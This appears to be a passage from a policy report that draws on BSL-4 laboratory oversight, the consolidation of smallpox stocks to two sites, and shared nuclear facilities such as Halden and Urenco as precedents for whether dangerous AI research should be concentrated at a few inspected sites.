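Countries seem to have built BSL-4 laboratories mainly because they feared disease, whether natural or spread deliberately. Construction increased after someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001 and the respiratory disease SARS spread through Asia in 2003. Covid-19 prompted more plans, and by early 2023 nine countries had announced 12 new laboratories. Five of those countries would be getting their first. Governments may also have wanted prestige, since a BSL-4 laboratory marks a country as a serious scientific power, but they have little reason to say so.

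Few of the laboratories are military. Of the 66 whose owners are known, governments run 41 as public health laboratories, and 13 are mainly for defence. In George Mason University's *A New Interactive Map Reveals Where the Deadliest Germs Are Studied* (2021), Gregory Koblentz, who helped to start the mapping project, says it is a misperception that most are top-secret military sites.

The best argument for spreading maximum-containment laboratories across more countries is that a country without one has to send its most dangerous samples abroad, which takes time during an outbreak. The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2013 caused 28,616 suspected cases and 11,310 deaths, according to Xia, Huang and colleagues (2019), *Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory User Training Program, China*. Early in 2023, Africa had only two working BSL-4 laboratories, in Gabon and South Africa. Sending samples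 abroad also carries some risk in transit and leaves a country dependent on another government's priorities. Local laboratories can also study diseases that rich countries neglect.

But diagnosis alone doesn't always require the strictest containment. Garbuglia and colleagues point out that for many tests, though not for growing a virus, staff can inactivate the sample and then work at a lower containment level. During the same Ebola epidemic, China helped Sierra Leone build a BSL-3 laboratory, not a BSL-4 one. Upkeep is also a burden. *Significance of High-Containment Biological Laboratories Performing Work During the COVID-19 Pandemic* acknowledges this even though it argues for regional laboratories.

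The argument from distance hardly applies to AI. An engineer in Nevada can examine a suspicious program from Nairobi within minutes, so no country needs a sealed site nearby for speed. The argument from dependence applies better, because a government that can't test a dangerous model itself must trust the findings of one that can.

### Did oversight keep up?

On paper, oversight kept up best with the risk of accidents and worst with the risk of misuse. King's College London scored the 27 countries that had or planned BSL-4 laboratories on biosafety (preventing accidental release), biosecurity (preventing theft and deliberate release) and oversight of dual-use research.

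| Area | Countries scoring high | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety | 21 | 2 | 4 |
| Biosecurity | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Dual-use research | 1 | 2 | 24 |

Canada was the only country to score high for dual-use research. Only 11 of the 27 countries had rules on information and computer security in these laboratories. That is a discouraging precedent for AI, because the most dangerous thing at an AI site is a file.

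Of the 62 laboratories with location data, 46 are or will be in cities, with more than 50,000 people living within 2.5 miles. Cities make it easier to hire scientists and reach hospitals, but an infected worker could pass a virus to many more people on the way home. The distance to the nearest city makes no difference to the risk from stolen AI model weights.

The scores rate laws rather than behaviour, and a second comparison shows that they support few firm conclusions. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (February 2026) compared published documents from ten members of the G20 group of large economies with ten components of American guidance, such as risk assessment, staff training and inventory management. Canada's documents fully matched all ten components. For some other countries, the results were nearly the opposite of the earlier scores.

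| Country | Biosafety score from King's College London, out of 20 | American components matched at least partly, out of 10, according to GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 20 | 10 |
| Australia | 20 | 10 |
| Japan | 19 | 0 |
| China | 18 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 18 | 8 |
| South Africa | 16 | 7 |
| India | 5 | 10 |

GAO gave Japan no credit because the country's general rules cover only some organisms, such as genetically modified ones, and GAO excluded documents with such limited scope. Japanese officials told GAO that research institutes generally take those rules into account for other organisms too. India's result probably arose because the London team gave points only for binding measures, such as laws and regulations, while GAO also accepted guidelines. Neither team checked whether laboratories follow the documents.

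So a government could pass one of these comparisons and fail the other even if its laboratories changed nothing. Anyone who wanted to know whether a sealed AI site in another country was safe would learn little from its written rules and would have to send inspectors.

### How often do pathogens get out?

The best-known estimate comes from the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby, who argued in 2014 for a moratorium on experiments that could create new pandemic pathogens. From 2004 to 2010, American BSL-3 laboratories working with listed dangerous agents recorded four staff infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this rate by the chance that one worker infected with a transmissible flu strain would start a widespread outbreak, which they put at between 5% and 60%. This gave the range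 mentioned earlier, 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year.

They also did the calculation per worker. Staff in the BSL-3 laboratories of one federal institute had suffered about one infection per hundred full-time years of work, which gave the higher range of 0.05% to 0.6%. Klotz and Sylvester's lower escape rate, 0.2%, equals the rate in the first step of the per-laboratory calculation. This agreement shouldn't add much confidence if both figures rest on the same few infections. With only four events, the record is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5%.

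The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose Rotterdam laboratory had made bird flu transmissible between ferrets, replied in 2015 that averages from other laboratories and pathogens were a poor guide to the risk at his. None of the four infections was with flu, and his staff had vaccines, antiviral drugs and extra barriers. Taking these into account, he estimated that such work would cause a pandemic less than once every 30 billion years on average.

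Fouchier was right that the average is a poor guide to a particular laboratory. But the risk he estimated is too small to observe, so it has to be calculated by multiplying the failure rates of successive safeguards. That calculation assumes the safeguards fail independently, and a careless or exhausted worker can defeat several at once. The American average is a more believable starting point, though it may well be too high for the best laboratories and is probably too low for badly run ones.

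Under-reporting affects every figure of this kind. Garbuglia and colleagues think the real number of accidents is higher than the published one, because many places don't require laboratories to report accidents or penalize them for failing to do so. The origin of Covid-19 is still disputed. If the virus came from a laboratory, that escape did more harm than all other recorded escapes combined.

### Does the risk follow the number of laboratories or their management?

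Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying deadly viruses, mapping project finds* (2023) reports the view of Filippa Lentzos, who started the mapping project with Koblentz, that more laboratories and more people working with dangerous pathogens mean higher risks. She must be right if everything else stays the same, but the BSL-4 record is too short to confirm it. At a rate of 0.2% per laboratory per year, 25 laboratories would have about one infection every 20 years, and 51 would have about one every ten. The chance of no infections in a decade would be 61% with 25 laboratories and 36% with 51, so a decade without an infection would be very weak evidence that the expansion had been safe.

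There is more evidence about management. Garbuglia and colleagues summarise a study that found 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal, and traced 69% to mistakes in procedure. Three quarters of the laboratory escapes involved pathogens from the second-highest risk group, and fewer than a tenth involved the highest. This may mean that BSL-4 containment works, but there are far fewer BSL-4 laboratories. Muluneh and colleagues counted 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories, about 32 for every BSL-4 laboratory.

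The SARS virus provides a clearer test. After the 2003 epidemic it escaped from laboratories six times, four of them from the same BSL-3 laboratory in China. Another escape was from a BSL-3 laboratory in Singapore, where investigators found poorly trained staff, bad record-keeping and faulty equipment. The sixth was from a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan. The four escapes from one laboratory strongly suggest that the number of laboratories was not the most important factor.

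Error rates also vary between individual workers. In experiments that used a fluorescent dye to reveal spills, people made between 1 and 26 errors per thousand pipetting steps, depending partly on their experience. That range is much wider than the twofold growth in the number of BSL-4 laboratories.

Other accidents had more ordinary causes. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a damaged wastewater pipe at a British high-containment site and started an outbreak among livestock. In 2019, expired disinfectant allowed *Brucella* bacteria to drift into the surrounding area in Lanzhou, China, and the authorities eventually reported 10,528 cases.

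Experience and money reduce such failures but don't eliminate them. In 2014 the CDC, which has run a BSL-4 laboratory for decades, failed to kill anthrax bacteria properly and sent out a flu sample contaminated with a deadly bird flu strain. Published records of such failures are also hard to compare, because an organisation that investigates and publishes its mistakes will look worse than one that hides them.

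Management probably matters more than the number of laboratories, but the number affects management. Each new laboratory needs trained people, who take time to train. China started its training programme for BSL-4 users only after it had set up its first such laboratory, in Wuhan. New laboratories are also more likely than existing ones to be in countries with weaker governance. King's College London ranked the 27 countries in its study by quality of governance, using measures such as corruption and accountability. Of the 51 working laboratories, 12 were in countries that scored in the lower half of the scale, compared with ten of the 18 planned or under construction.

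This supports the suspicion that the last site to open will be the worst, but it isn't a rule, since Singapore and Japan, which both scored well, were also planning laboratories. If AI sites multiplied in the same way, the first few would probably go to countries with strong institutions and many experts, and the later ones to countries that wanted their own for security or pride.

### Rules that restrict the work

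The United States has recently restricted experiments rather than labs. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to pause or review funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy. The White House missed the deadline for that policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the National Institutes of Health, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay.

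The policy finally came out in July 2026. It bans federal funding, at home or abroad, for work that could have serious consequences for society if the work aims to produce any of seven outcomes or carries a substantial risk of doing so. These outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating an extinct one (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Researchers and their institutions must declare that a project falls outside the ban, and a single independent board will review doubtful cases for all agencies. The health department, HHS, says work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostics can continue.

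Even some scientists who wanted tighter control are uneasy about the policy's wording. Lipsitch thinks it could be too loose or too strict in practice, and the immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks it will scare people away from infectious disease research in general. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports both views and adds that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis. Because tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, it is an odd target for a rule about catastrophes. Its inclusion suggests that officials can easily restrict too much research when they have to judge experiments by their possible results.

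Banning the worst experiments has an advantage over closing laboratories, because scientists from a closed laboratory could do the same experiments elsewhere. A ban lowers the risk in every laboratory that would have done those experiments, though it does not fix faults such as leaking drains. The two measures address different parts of the danger, and a government could use both.

Enforcement would be the weak point of a similar policy for AI. The policy works by withholding federal money and can ban offenders from new grants for up to five years. Extending it to privately funded research would need an act of Congress. That leaves a modest gap in biology, where universities depend heavily on grants, but a similar rule would miss nearly all research at frontier AI companies, which mostly pay for their own. Even where AI meets biology, the government has so far chosen monitoring over a ban.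 Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes a group of agencies that will track advances in the field, while federal money for biological research that uses AI continues.

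## What happened when smallpox virus was confined to two sites?

The number of laboratories holding smallpox virus has fallen sharply, even as BSL-4 laboratories have multiplied. At least 75 laboratories had the virus in 1975. By the end of 1983 only two were known to have it, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union, and the official number has been two ever since.

Smallpox killed up to 30% of the people who caught it, and an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, after a worldwide vaccination campaign. From then on, a laboratory was the most likely source of any new outbreak.

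### From 75 laboratories to two

WHO first had to find out which laboratories had the virus. In 1975 its staff wrote to governments and to the directors of 823 virus laboratories, and searched medical journals for papers by anyone who had worked with the virus. WHO counted 75 laboratories that held it, many of which had only kept a sample in a freezer to compare with material from suspected cases. The true number was a little higher, because several laboratories told WHO in good faith that they had none and later found some.

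WHO couldn't order anyone to give up the virus. In May 1976 its governing body, the World Health Assembly, urged laboratories to destroy their stocks if they didn't need them. WHO's staff then asked each holder to destroy its stocks or send them to one of a few approved centres. Most agreed within about a year.

| Year | Laboratories known to hold the virus |
|---|---|
| 1975 | 75 |
| 1977 | 18 |
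| 1978 | 13 |
| 1979 | 7 |
| 1981 | 4 |
| 1983 | 2 |

Most of the remaining holders were laboratories that still wanted the virus, but an accident changed many of their minds. On 11 August 1978 Janet Parker, a 40-year-old medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with a headache and muscle pains. Doctors diagnosed smallpox 13 days later, and on 11 September she became the last person known to have died of it. Her mother caught the disease and recovered. Parker had worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory. Its head, Henry Bedson, examined the samples that confirmed her illness and took his own life while in quarantine.

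Nobody has established how the virus reached Parker. In the official report, *Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence*, Shooter (1980) favoured the idea that it had travelled up a duct. When the government's safety regulator prosecuted the university, expert witnesses called that route very unlikely, and the magistrates dismissed the case. Mortimer (2018), reviewing a book by the microbiologist Mark Pallen, reports another explanation, that Parker had gone into one of the laboratory's rooms without permission. This explanation rests on a hint given 40 years later by someone close to the events. It is hard to be confident of fixing a leak whose cause is unknown, which strengthens the case for closing the laboratory.

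A photographer in the same department had caught a milder form of smallpox in 1966, in an outbreak that affected 73 people. In 1973 an infection at a London laboratory led to two deaths. Britain's three known escapes of this period therefore came from only two laboratories, and the last happened after an inquiry into the second had recommended stricter precautions.

The effort to reduce the number of laboratories may have added to the danger in Birmingham. In 1977 WHO refused to make Bedson's laboratory an approved centre, partly on safety grounds. Shooter's team found that Bedson then did more work, so as to finish before the laboratory closed, while telling WHO he was doing less. The university disputed much of the team's report. Still, a deadline for closing a laboratory gives its staff a reason to hurry, as would giving an AI company a year to move its riskiest experiments to a shared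 site.

By the end of 1979, five of the eight European laboratories that still had the virus had given it up. The Netherlands sent its stock to the CDC in Atlanta in 1981, and Britain sent its last one there in 1982. South Africa held out longest. It hadn't used its virus for years, but it was politically isolated and feared that without a stock it couldn't diagnose a suspected case. According to *Post-Eradication Operations*, a chapter of WHO's history of the campaign, the British virologist Keith Dumbell solved this by supplying harmless fragments of the virus's DNA, which can't reproduce. South Africa destroyed its stock in December 1983 while he watched.

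### Why two, and not one or none?

The commission that certified the end of smallpox had allowed up to four laboratories to keep the virus. One of its scientific reasons was diagnosis, since doctors were still reporting suspected cases. WHO's headquarters received 131 such reports between 1980 and 1986, all of them false alarms.

The other was a puzzle about "whitepox", the name for viruses that laboratories in the Netherlands and Moscow had found in animal tissue and that looked just like smallpox virus. If wild animals carried it, smallpox could return. Researchers in Britain and Atlanta compared the DNA and found that whitepox was smallpox virus, which had probably contaminated the samples in the laboratory. This is a good argument for having more than one laboratory that can handle the virus, because the Moscow team would otherwise have been checking its own work.

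By 1986, however, the reasons for keeping live smallpox virus had largely gone. WHO's expert committee decided that DNA fragments were enough for diagnosis and that no remaining research justified keeping the live virus, so it recommended destroying both stocks.

Science therefore explains why a few laboratories kept the virus for a few years, but not why two still do. Atlanta and Moscow were practical choices because both had tested samples throughout the campaign and had new high-security laboratories that their governments were willing to pay for. But one of them could have done the testing alone. Both probably kept the virus because neither superpower would leave the other with the only known stock of a potential weapon, especially once the world had stopped vaccinating. This is an inference from the politics of the time, but it fits with KFF's account that in 2011 the United States and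 Russia jointly led the campaign to keep the stocks.

WHO did plan for redundancy with the vaccine, and chose Geneva and New Delhi so that the depots would be in two countries. In the New Delhi depot, the temperature swung between −10°C and +10°C instead of staying at −20°C, and heavy rain caused flooding. WHO moved everything to Geneva in 1984 and looked for another country. Japan and the United States refused because the vaccine came from calf skin and might carry foot-and-mouth disease. The committee settled for splitting the stock between Geneva and Lausanne, about 60 kilometres apart, which protects against a fire at one depot but not against anything that affects all of Switzerland.

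### Who inspects the sites and approves the research?

The American stock is still at the CDC. Russia moved its stock in 1994 from Moscow to Vector, a state research centre in Siberia. An international team led by WHO is supposed to inspect each site every two years. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), the same experts visit both sites, using a European standard covering 16 elements of laboratory safety and security, and WHO publishes their reports. At the latest inspection of the CDC, in April and May 2026, the team read documents, toured the laboratory and talked to staff. It found nothing that needed immediate correction, though WHO asked for a plan to deal with lesser issues.

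Scientists who want to use live virus must submit a proposal to WHO's advisory committee on smallpox virus research, which has members from every region of the world. The committee assesses the proposal and WHO's staff decide whether to approve it. In 2018 they approved ten continuing projects. The work must take place in the maximum-containment laboratory at one of the two sites. WHO's rules also prohibit genetic engineering of the virus and any attempt to make live virus from DNA, and no other laboratory may hold more than 20% of its genome. But these rules are recommendations, and governments have to write them into their laws.

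No escape from either site is known. That is encouraging, but two sites since the start of 1984 amount to only about 85 site-years. If each site had a 1% yearly chance of an escape, there would be a 43% chance of no escapes over that time. WHO also raised its safety standards in the same years, so the effect of having fewer laboratories can't be separated from the effect of having better ones.

### What the official count missed

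In June 2014 staff clearing a storeroom at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland found 16 old vials labelled as smallpox or suspected of containing it. Six held live virus, including a strain nobody had recorded before. The vials dated from the 1950s, so they had been there throughout WHO's search and for 30 years after the official number of sites reached two. The storeroom belonged to a laboratory of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems* quotes a review which found that neither agency had made any one person responsible for the space and its contents. Similar stocks had turned up in California and Tanzania in 1979. Since WHO's count relied on what laboratories knew they had, it is quite possible that other stocks remain.

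A government could also hide a stock deliberately. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who left for the United States in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had produced large quantities of smallpox virus for weapons. If so, it did this while WHO was inspecting and approving its official laboratory. WHO's inspectors examine how safely a declared site operates, and they have no mandate to search for undeclared ones.

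Vector has also had accidents. In 2004 a scientist there died after pricking herself with a needle contaminated with Ebola. In September 2019 a gas cylinder exploded during repair work, starting a fire, blowing out windows and burning a worker. The Russian authorities said there was no dangerous biological material in the room, and there is no sign that any virus escaped. WHO's team had inspected Vector's containment facilities less than eight months earlier. Inspectors who visit every two years can check a site's equipment and procedures, but they can't do much about what a repair crew brings in later.

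The greatest challenge to the count of two sites came from a Canadian team that rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox virus, without having a sample. The researchers used its published genetic sequence to order ten long pieces of DNA from a company. They put the pieces into cells infected with another virus of the same family, which joined them and started the new virus reproducing. The team told WHO's committee in 2016 and published the method in January 2018. Horsepox isn't known to be dangerous to people, but the smallpox sequence is public too. *Cases of high consequence infectious diseases identified in the UK, 1962–2023* treats the experiment as a demonstration that someone could make smallpox virus the same way.

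Making the virus would still take skill and a supplier willing to make the DNA. But since the experiment, confining the existing stocks no longer ensures that nobody else can obtain the virus. Laboratories had been more willing to manage without live stocks partly because they had fragments and sequences, and someone could now use those same sequences to make a new stock.

### Should the last stocks be destroyed?

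The 1986 recommendation was the first of several. Kreeger's *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists* reports that in September 1994 a ten-member WHO committee agreed unanimously that the danger of an outbreak or biological attack outweighed the value of research. In 1996 the World Health Assembly set June 1999 as the date for destroying the virus, then postponed it. By 2011 the United States wanted five more years. The Assembly allowed three more years after two days of argument, in which Iran led the countries that wanted the virus destroyed.

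Supporters of destroying the stocks point out that a destroyed stock can't leak. Smallpox vaccine is made from a different virus, so manufacturers don't need smallpox virus, and researchers have its full genome. A review commissioned by WHO in 2010 found that the live stocks served no essential public health purpose. In 2018 most of the advisory committee thought that new vaccines didn't require live virus either, but the members were divided about whether diagnostic tests did.

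The best scientific argument for keeping the virus is that researchers need it to test drugs. There are no smallpox patients to treat in a trial, so researchers test drugs on related viruses in animals and on live smallpox virus in the laboratory. The US approved the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, in 2018, and the committee wanted a second that worked differently. That seems prudent, since some patients with mpox, a related disease, have since developed resistant infections during long treatment. The US approved such a drug, brincidofovir, in 2021, but WHO's *Progress reports* (2025) records that the committee still recommended developing more. The research will never be finished if each new drug leads to a project to develop another.

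Those who want to keep the stocks also cite the possibility of hidden or synthetic virus, against which the world would need good drugs and tests. But the possibility of synthesis can support either side. Destroying the stocks is less useful if someone could make the virus again, but keeping them is also less necessary if approved scientists could do the same when needed.

According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee has reached a consensus that the virus should be kept, to prepare for smallpox and to help with mpox. The World Health Assembly endorsed this in 2024 and plans to review it by 2029. The scientific case for destruction seems stronger than that decision suggests. But nobody could verify that a government had destroyed its last vial, so each of the two holders has a reason to keep its own stock.

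### How far does this apply to AI?

The smallpox count was incomplete but informative, because until recently anyone who wanted the virus had to get a sample from someone who had it. Model weights are far easier to copy, and a rival with enough chips and data can train a similar model without stealing anything. An inspector who confirmed that two sites held a dangerous model would therefore learn much less about who else had it.

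Consolidation would also be harder to negotiate for AI than it was for smallpox. Most laboratories gave up the virus when they had little further use for it. WHO offered outside scientists the use of the remaining centres for approved experiments, and by the mid-1980s none had asked. AI companies expect their most capable models to earn them a lot of money, so written requests are unlikely to be enough. South Africa is perhaps the more useful precedent, because it gave up its stock once it had another way to make its own diagnoses. A government might likewise do without its own sealed AI site if it had another way to test foreign models itself.

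## What do shared nuclear facilities show about one site and several?

A government without its own site has to rely on someone else's. Many governments have done this with test reactors and uranium plants, some since the 1950s. How well it worked depended heavily on what the partners shared.

### The reactor that 19 countries used

The Halden reactor in southern Norway tested fuel and materials for nuclear power stations in much of the world. It began operating in 1959 under Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), and national organisations in 19 countries financed a joint research programme there. Norway paid about 35% of the cost according to IFE's *The Halden Reactor Project*, or about 30% according to World Nuclear News' *Halden Reactor to be decommissioned*. Membership was good value for the other countries. The United States contributed $2.85 million and received the benefits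 of a three-year programme costing $40 million, according to NRC (1999).

At that price, few countries had much reason to keep a rival reactor going. Idaho National Laboratory, which runs test reactors for the US government, says this kind of testing gradually consolidated until only Halden remained. Halden had become a single point of failure, one part whose failure brings down the whole, apparently without anyone deciding that there should be only one site.

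Halden's closure left an American programme to develop safer fuels without two main kinds of test, according to *Feasibility of Power Ramp Testing in the Advanced Test Reactor*. Both were especially hard to do elsewhere. In one, operators change a fuel rod's power quickly while water flows past it as it would in a commercial reactor. In the other, a loss-of-coolant test, they remove the cooling water to see how the rod bursts. The United States had lost its own ability to do loss-of-coolant tests in the mid-1980s. After Halden closed, only one reactor in the world, in Russia, could do them, according to *US restores loss of coolant safety testing capability*.

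The Halden reactor closed because of money and age. It stopped in March 2018, and in June IFE, the Norwegian foundation that ran it, announced that the reactor would never restart. IFE had lost more than €18 million on its nuclear work in seven years. Split among the 19 countries in the research programme, that is about €135,000 a year each, which they could surely have afforded, though keeping a 60-year-old reactor going might have cost far more than the past losses. But the countries had paid for a research programme. The decision about the reactor belonged to IFE's board, and IFE couldn't carry the risk alone.

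Halden's users were unprepared for its closure. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Leads Effort to Fill Testing Void Created by Norwegian Reactor Shutdown* (2018) describes a meeting in Idaho less than two weeks after the announcement, at which regulators, companies and laboratories agreed that no single facility could do everything Halden had done. Three companies developing new fuels had to find other sites for experiments they had planned at Halden. Sven van den Berghe, of the Belgian nuclear research centre, said the industry "will not put all its eggs in one basket again".

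Halden's research results have been preserved better than its research capabilities. IFE finished compiling a database of the experiments in 2023, and a Swedish laboratory has been examining leftover samples, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Halden Reactor Project*.

The closure also brought old misconduct to light. In 2019, during the restructuring, IFE's management heard of possible irregularities in Halden's contract research. IFE's *Report on the Halden reactor investigation* says that data or test setups were altered in five projects for four customers between 1995 and 2003, and that the changes were concealed well enough to be very hard to detect. Three of the customers said this had no safety consequences, and the fourth neither confirmed nor denied it. The investigators found no irregularities in the joint programme, perhaps because many organisations from different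 countries examined its results, whereas each contract project had a single customer, who would have struggled to repeat the test elsewhere.

### Spreading the tests over several reactors

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), which had sponsored the Halden project, replaced it with a network called FIDES, the Framework for Irradiation Experiments. Members pay a fee and share the results, as they did at Halden, but the experiments take place in several existing reactors. The organisations that want a particular experiment pay for much of it.

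The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Framework for Irradiation Experiments II (FIDES-II) Strategic Plan* (2023) says that members who share nuclear facilities should first prevent further losses, then extend what the surviving reactors can do, and then add redundancy. The plan recommends redundancy because a reactor may become unavailable without warning, and because each facility may bias its results in its own way, which nobody can discover without repeating the experiment elsewhere.

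The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *NEA Framework for Irradiation Experiments (FIDES)* (2019) listed proposals for reactors in Belgium, the Czech Republic, France, Japan and Russia, with an American one under discussion. The Russian proposal, for loss-of-coolant tests, was among the three most mature, but Russia is no longer a member. If the agency had moved everything from Halden to the Russian reactor, the only one that could still do those tests, the other members would have lost their site a second time. Instead, the network lost one reactor out of several, and the United States has since restored its own loss-of-coolant testing.

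Rebuilding still took a long time, even though other reactors were already standing. Nine experimental programmes are now under way, with 14 countries and the European Commission taking part, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Second Framework for Irradiation Experiments (FIDES‑II)*. But OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2026) reports that the members completed several of the reactor experiments only in 2025, seven years after Halden closed.

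The network has also suffered from shared causes of failure. Within about five years of Halden's closure, major test reactors in France, Japan and Canada also shut down for good, each after more than fifty years of service. They wore out at around the same time because governments had built them in the same era.

### Five reactors and a shortage of isotopes

Two of the world's old reactors had already failed together, with worse consequences. Hospitals use technetium-99m, a weakly radioactive substance, to make images of the heart, bones and other organs. It forms when molybdenum-99 decays, and only a handful of research reactors produced molybdenum-99. Half of any batch decays within 66 hours and only about 17% is left after a week, so nobody can stockpile it against a shutdown.

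The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, gave these as the typical shares of large-scale production:

| Reactor | Country | Typical share |
|---|---|---|
| NRU | Canada | 40% |
| HFR | Netherlands | 30% |
| BR-2 | Belgium | 10–15% |
| Safari-1 | South Africa | 10–15% |
| OSIRIS | France | 5–8% |

The 52-year-old NRU reactor went into a long unplanned shutdown in 2009. HFR was 48 and due for major repairs within a year, according to World Nuclear News' *Global links for nuclear medicine* (2009). Both were out of action for extended periods in 2009 and 2010. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Medical radioisotopes* reports that shortages of medical isotopes reached 70% of world demand at times. This was exactly the two reactors' combined share. Hospitals cancelled or delayed many scans.

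The world needed nearly everything the five reactors made, so even though they were in five countries, they were what Blanken and Lepore call expanded capacity rather than redundancy. With two shut down, supply would still have been about 40% short if the other three had doubled their output. All five were more than forty years old, as Physics World's *Medical isotope shortages could become commonplace* pointed out, so a second failure during the first was never a remote possibility.

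Research reactors stop regularly for refuelling and maintenance, and the Belgian one ran for at most 115 days a year. An easy part of the remedy was to coordinate operators' schedules so that fewer reactors would stop at once. World Nuclear News' *Economics key to secure isotope supplies* reports that this helped to stabilise supply, though the NEA thought the underlying economics were still unsustainable. By 2016, producers had got better at coping with unplanned shutdowns, according to NucNet's *Isotope shortages have been reduced but vulnerabilities remain warns report* (2016).

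The comparison matters most for AI sites that other people depend on daily, for example to test models before release. To cover for a lost site, the others would have to keep computing power and staff idle, an expense that is hard to defend in a year when nothing goes wrong.

### ITER and the price of agreeing on one site

One shared site might be cheaper and simpler than several, even if it is too fragile. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, suggests that the saving can be smaller than expected. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States.

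The partners first had to agree where to put the reactor. Japan and the European Union each wanted it, and the contest between the last two candidate sites lasted about 18 months, until June 2005. Japan gave way in return for a fifth of the staff posts, more of the contracts than its contribution would have earned, and new research facilities in Japan that Europe would help pay for. So some of the work went to a second country even though the partners had chosen a single site for the reactor.

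ITER's members mostly contribute components rather than money, because each wants its own companies to learn the technology. Europe and South Korea, for instance, split the work of making the nine sections of the steel vessel that will hold the hot gas. Some sections arrived with edges too uneven to weld together as planned, and repairing them contributed to years of delay. ITER was originally due to start operating in 2016. Under the schedule its managers presented in July 2024, research operation begins in 2034, and experiments with the fuel mixture meant to produce large amounts of fusion power begin in 2039.

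Sharing does not explain all of this, since nobody has built such a machine before and the pandemic disrupted work. Still, governments that want a "CERN for AI", a joint laboratory modelled on Europe's particle physics centre, could expect similar haggling over its location and contracts, in a field where models go out of date within months.

### How Urenco shared its centrifuges

Fuel tests and fusion research involve few secrets that could help someone make a weapon. Uranium enrichment is a closer match for dangerous AI research, because the same equipment can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb.

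Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need about 3.5%, and weapons usually need about 93%. A centrifuge raises the proportion by spinning uranium gas at high speed in a cylinder. The heavier atoms drift towards the wall, and the gas nearer the centre passes to the next machine in a long series. Reaching 3.5% takes six-tenths of the work needed to reach 93%. According to the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), enough centrifuges to make material for a bomb would fit in a good-sized conference room. A stolen design is therefore very useful to a government that wants to work in secret.

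Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco in 1971 to develop centrifuges together. They mainly wanted to share costs, but they also hoped joint control would prevent the technology from spreading. Under the Treaty of Almelo, a Joint Committee of the three governments decides unanimously on matters such as secrecy, customers, technology transfers and the location of plants, while Urenco runs the business.

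The partners had meant to choose one centrifuge design, but each had already spent heavily on its own, and in 1974 they agreed to keep developing them separately. They also repeatedly revised the rules on who paid for new plants. They reorganised Urenco as a single international operation only in 1993, with plant design mainly in Britain, manufacturing in the Netherlands and research in Germany. After that, any country that left would have found it difficult to make new centrifuges alone.

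By then the worst had happened. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, sets out the steps:

- In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. Within a week he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo. He had no clearance for it, but he went many times with his employers' consent.
- In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services.
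- Late that year the Dutch partner asked him to translate the designs of two advanced German centrifuges, the G-1 and G-2, into Dutch. He had them for 16 days without supervision.
- In October 1975 FDO moved him away from enrichment work because the Dutch authorities had grown suspicious.
- That December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

Pakistan enriched its first uranium in April 1978. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the conviction because he hadn't received a proper summons. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* reports that an official Dutch inquiry could not prove beyond doubt that he had deliberately taken secrets, but found it plausible that Pakistan had gained from him. His network later sold centrifuges or parts to Iran and Libya,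 and probably to North Korea.

A purely national project could have made the same mistakes. An employer let in a man without clearance, and nobody watched him with the documents. But when partners share designs, a careless contractor working for any one of them can expose the designs to theft. A purely Dutch project would have had no German designs to lose. Khan got access to the German G-2 design through a contractor outside Germany, and Pakistan adapted it for its more advanced centrifuge.

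Urenco has since opened more plants while reducing the number of people who know how the centrifuges work and could give away the design. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, explain that a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), came to own the centrifuge designs. Urenco and the French company Areva each held half of ETC under a 2005 treaty. The plants that use ETC's machines, including one that Urenco opened in New Mexico in 2010, are "black boxes" whose operators don't have access to the technology inside. There are some exceptions, because regulators need to know that a plant is safe and somebody has to assemble the machines.

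### Eurodif kept the technology in France

Eurodif, founded in 1973, avoided Urenco's problem from the start because only France held the sensitive technology, which left its partners little to steal. France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran paid for one enrichment plant on French soil, and each was to receive uranium in proportion to its investment. The plant used an older method that pumps uranium gas through more than a thousand stages of porous membranes.

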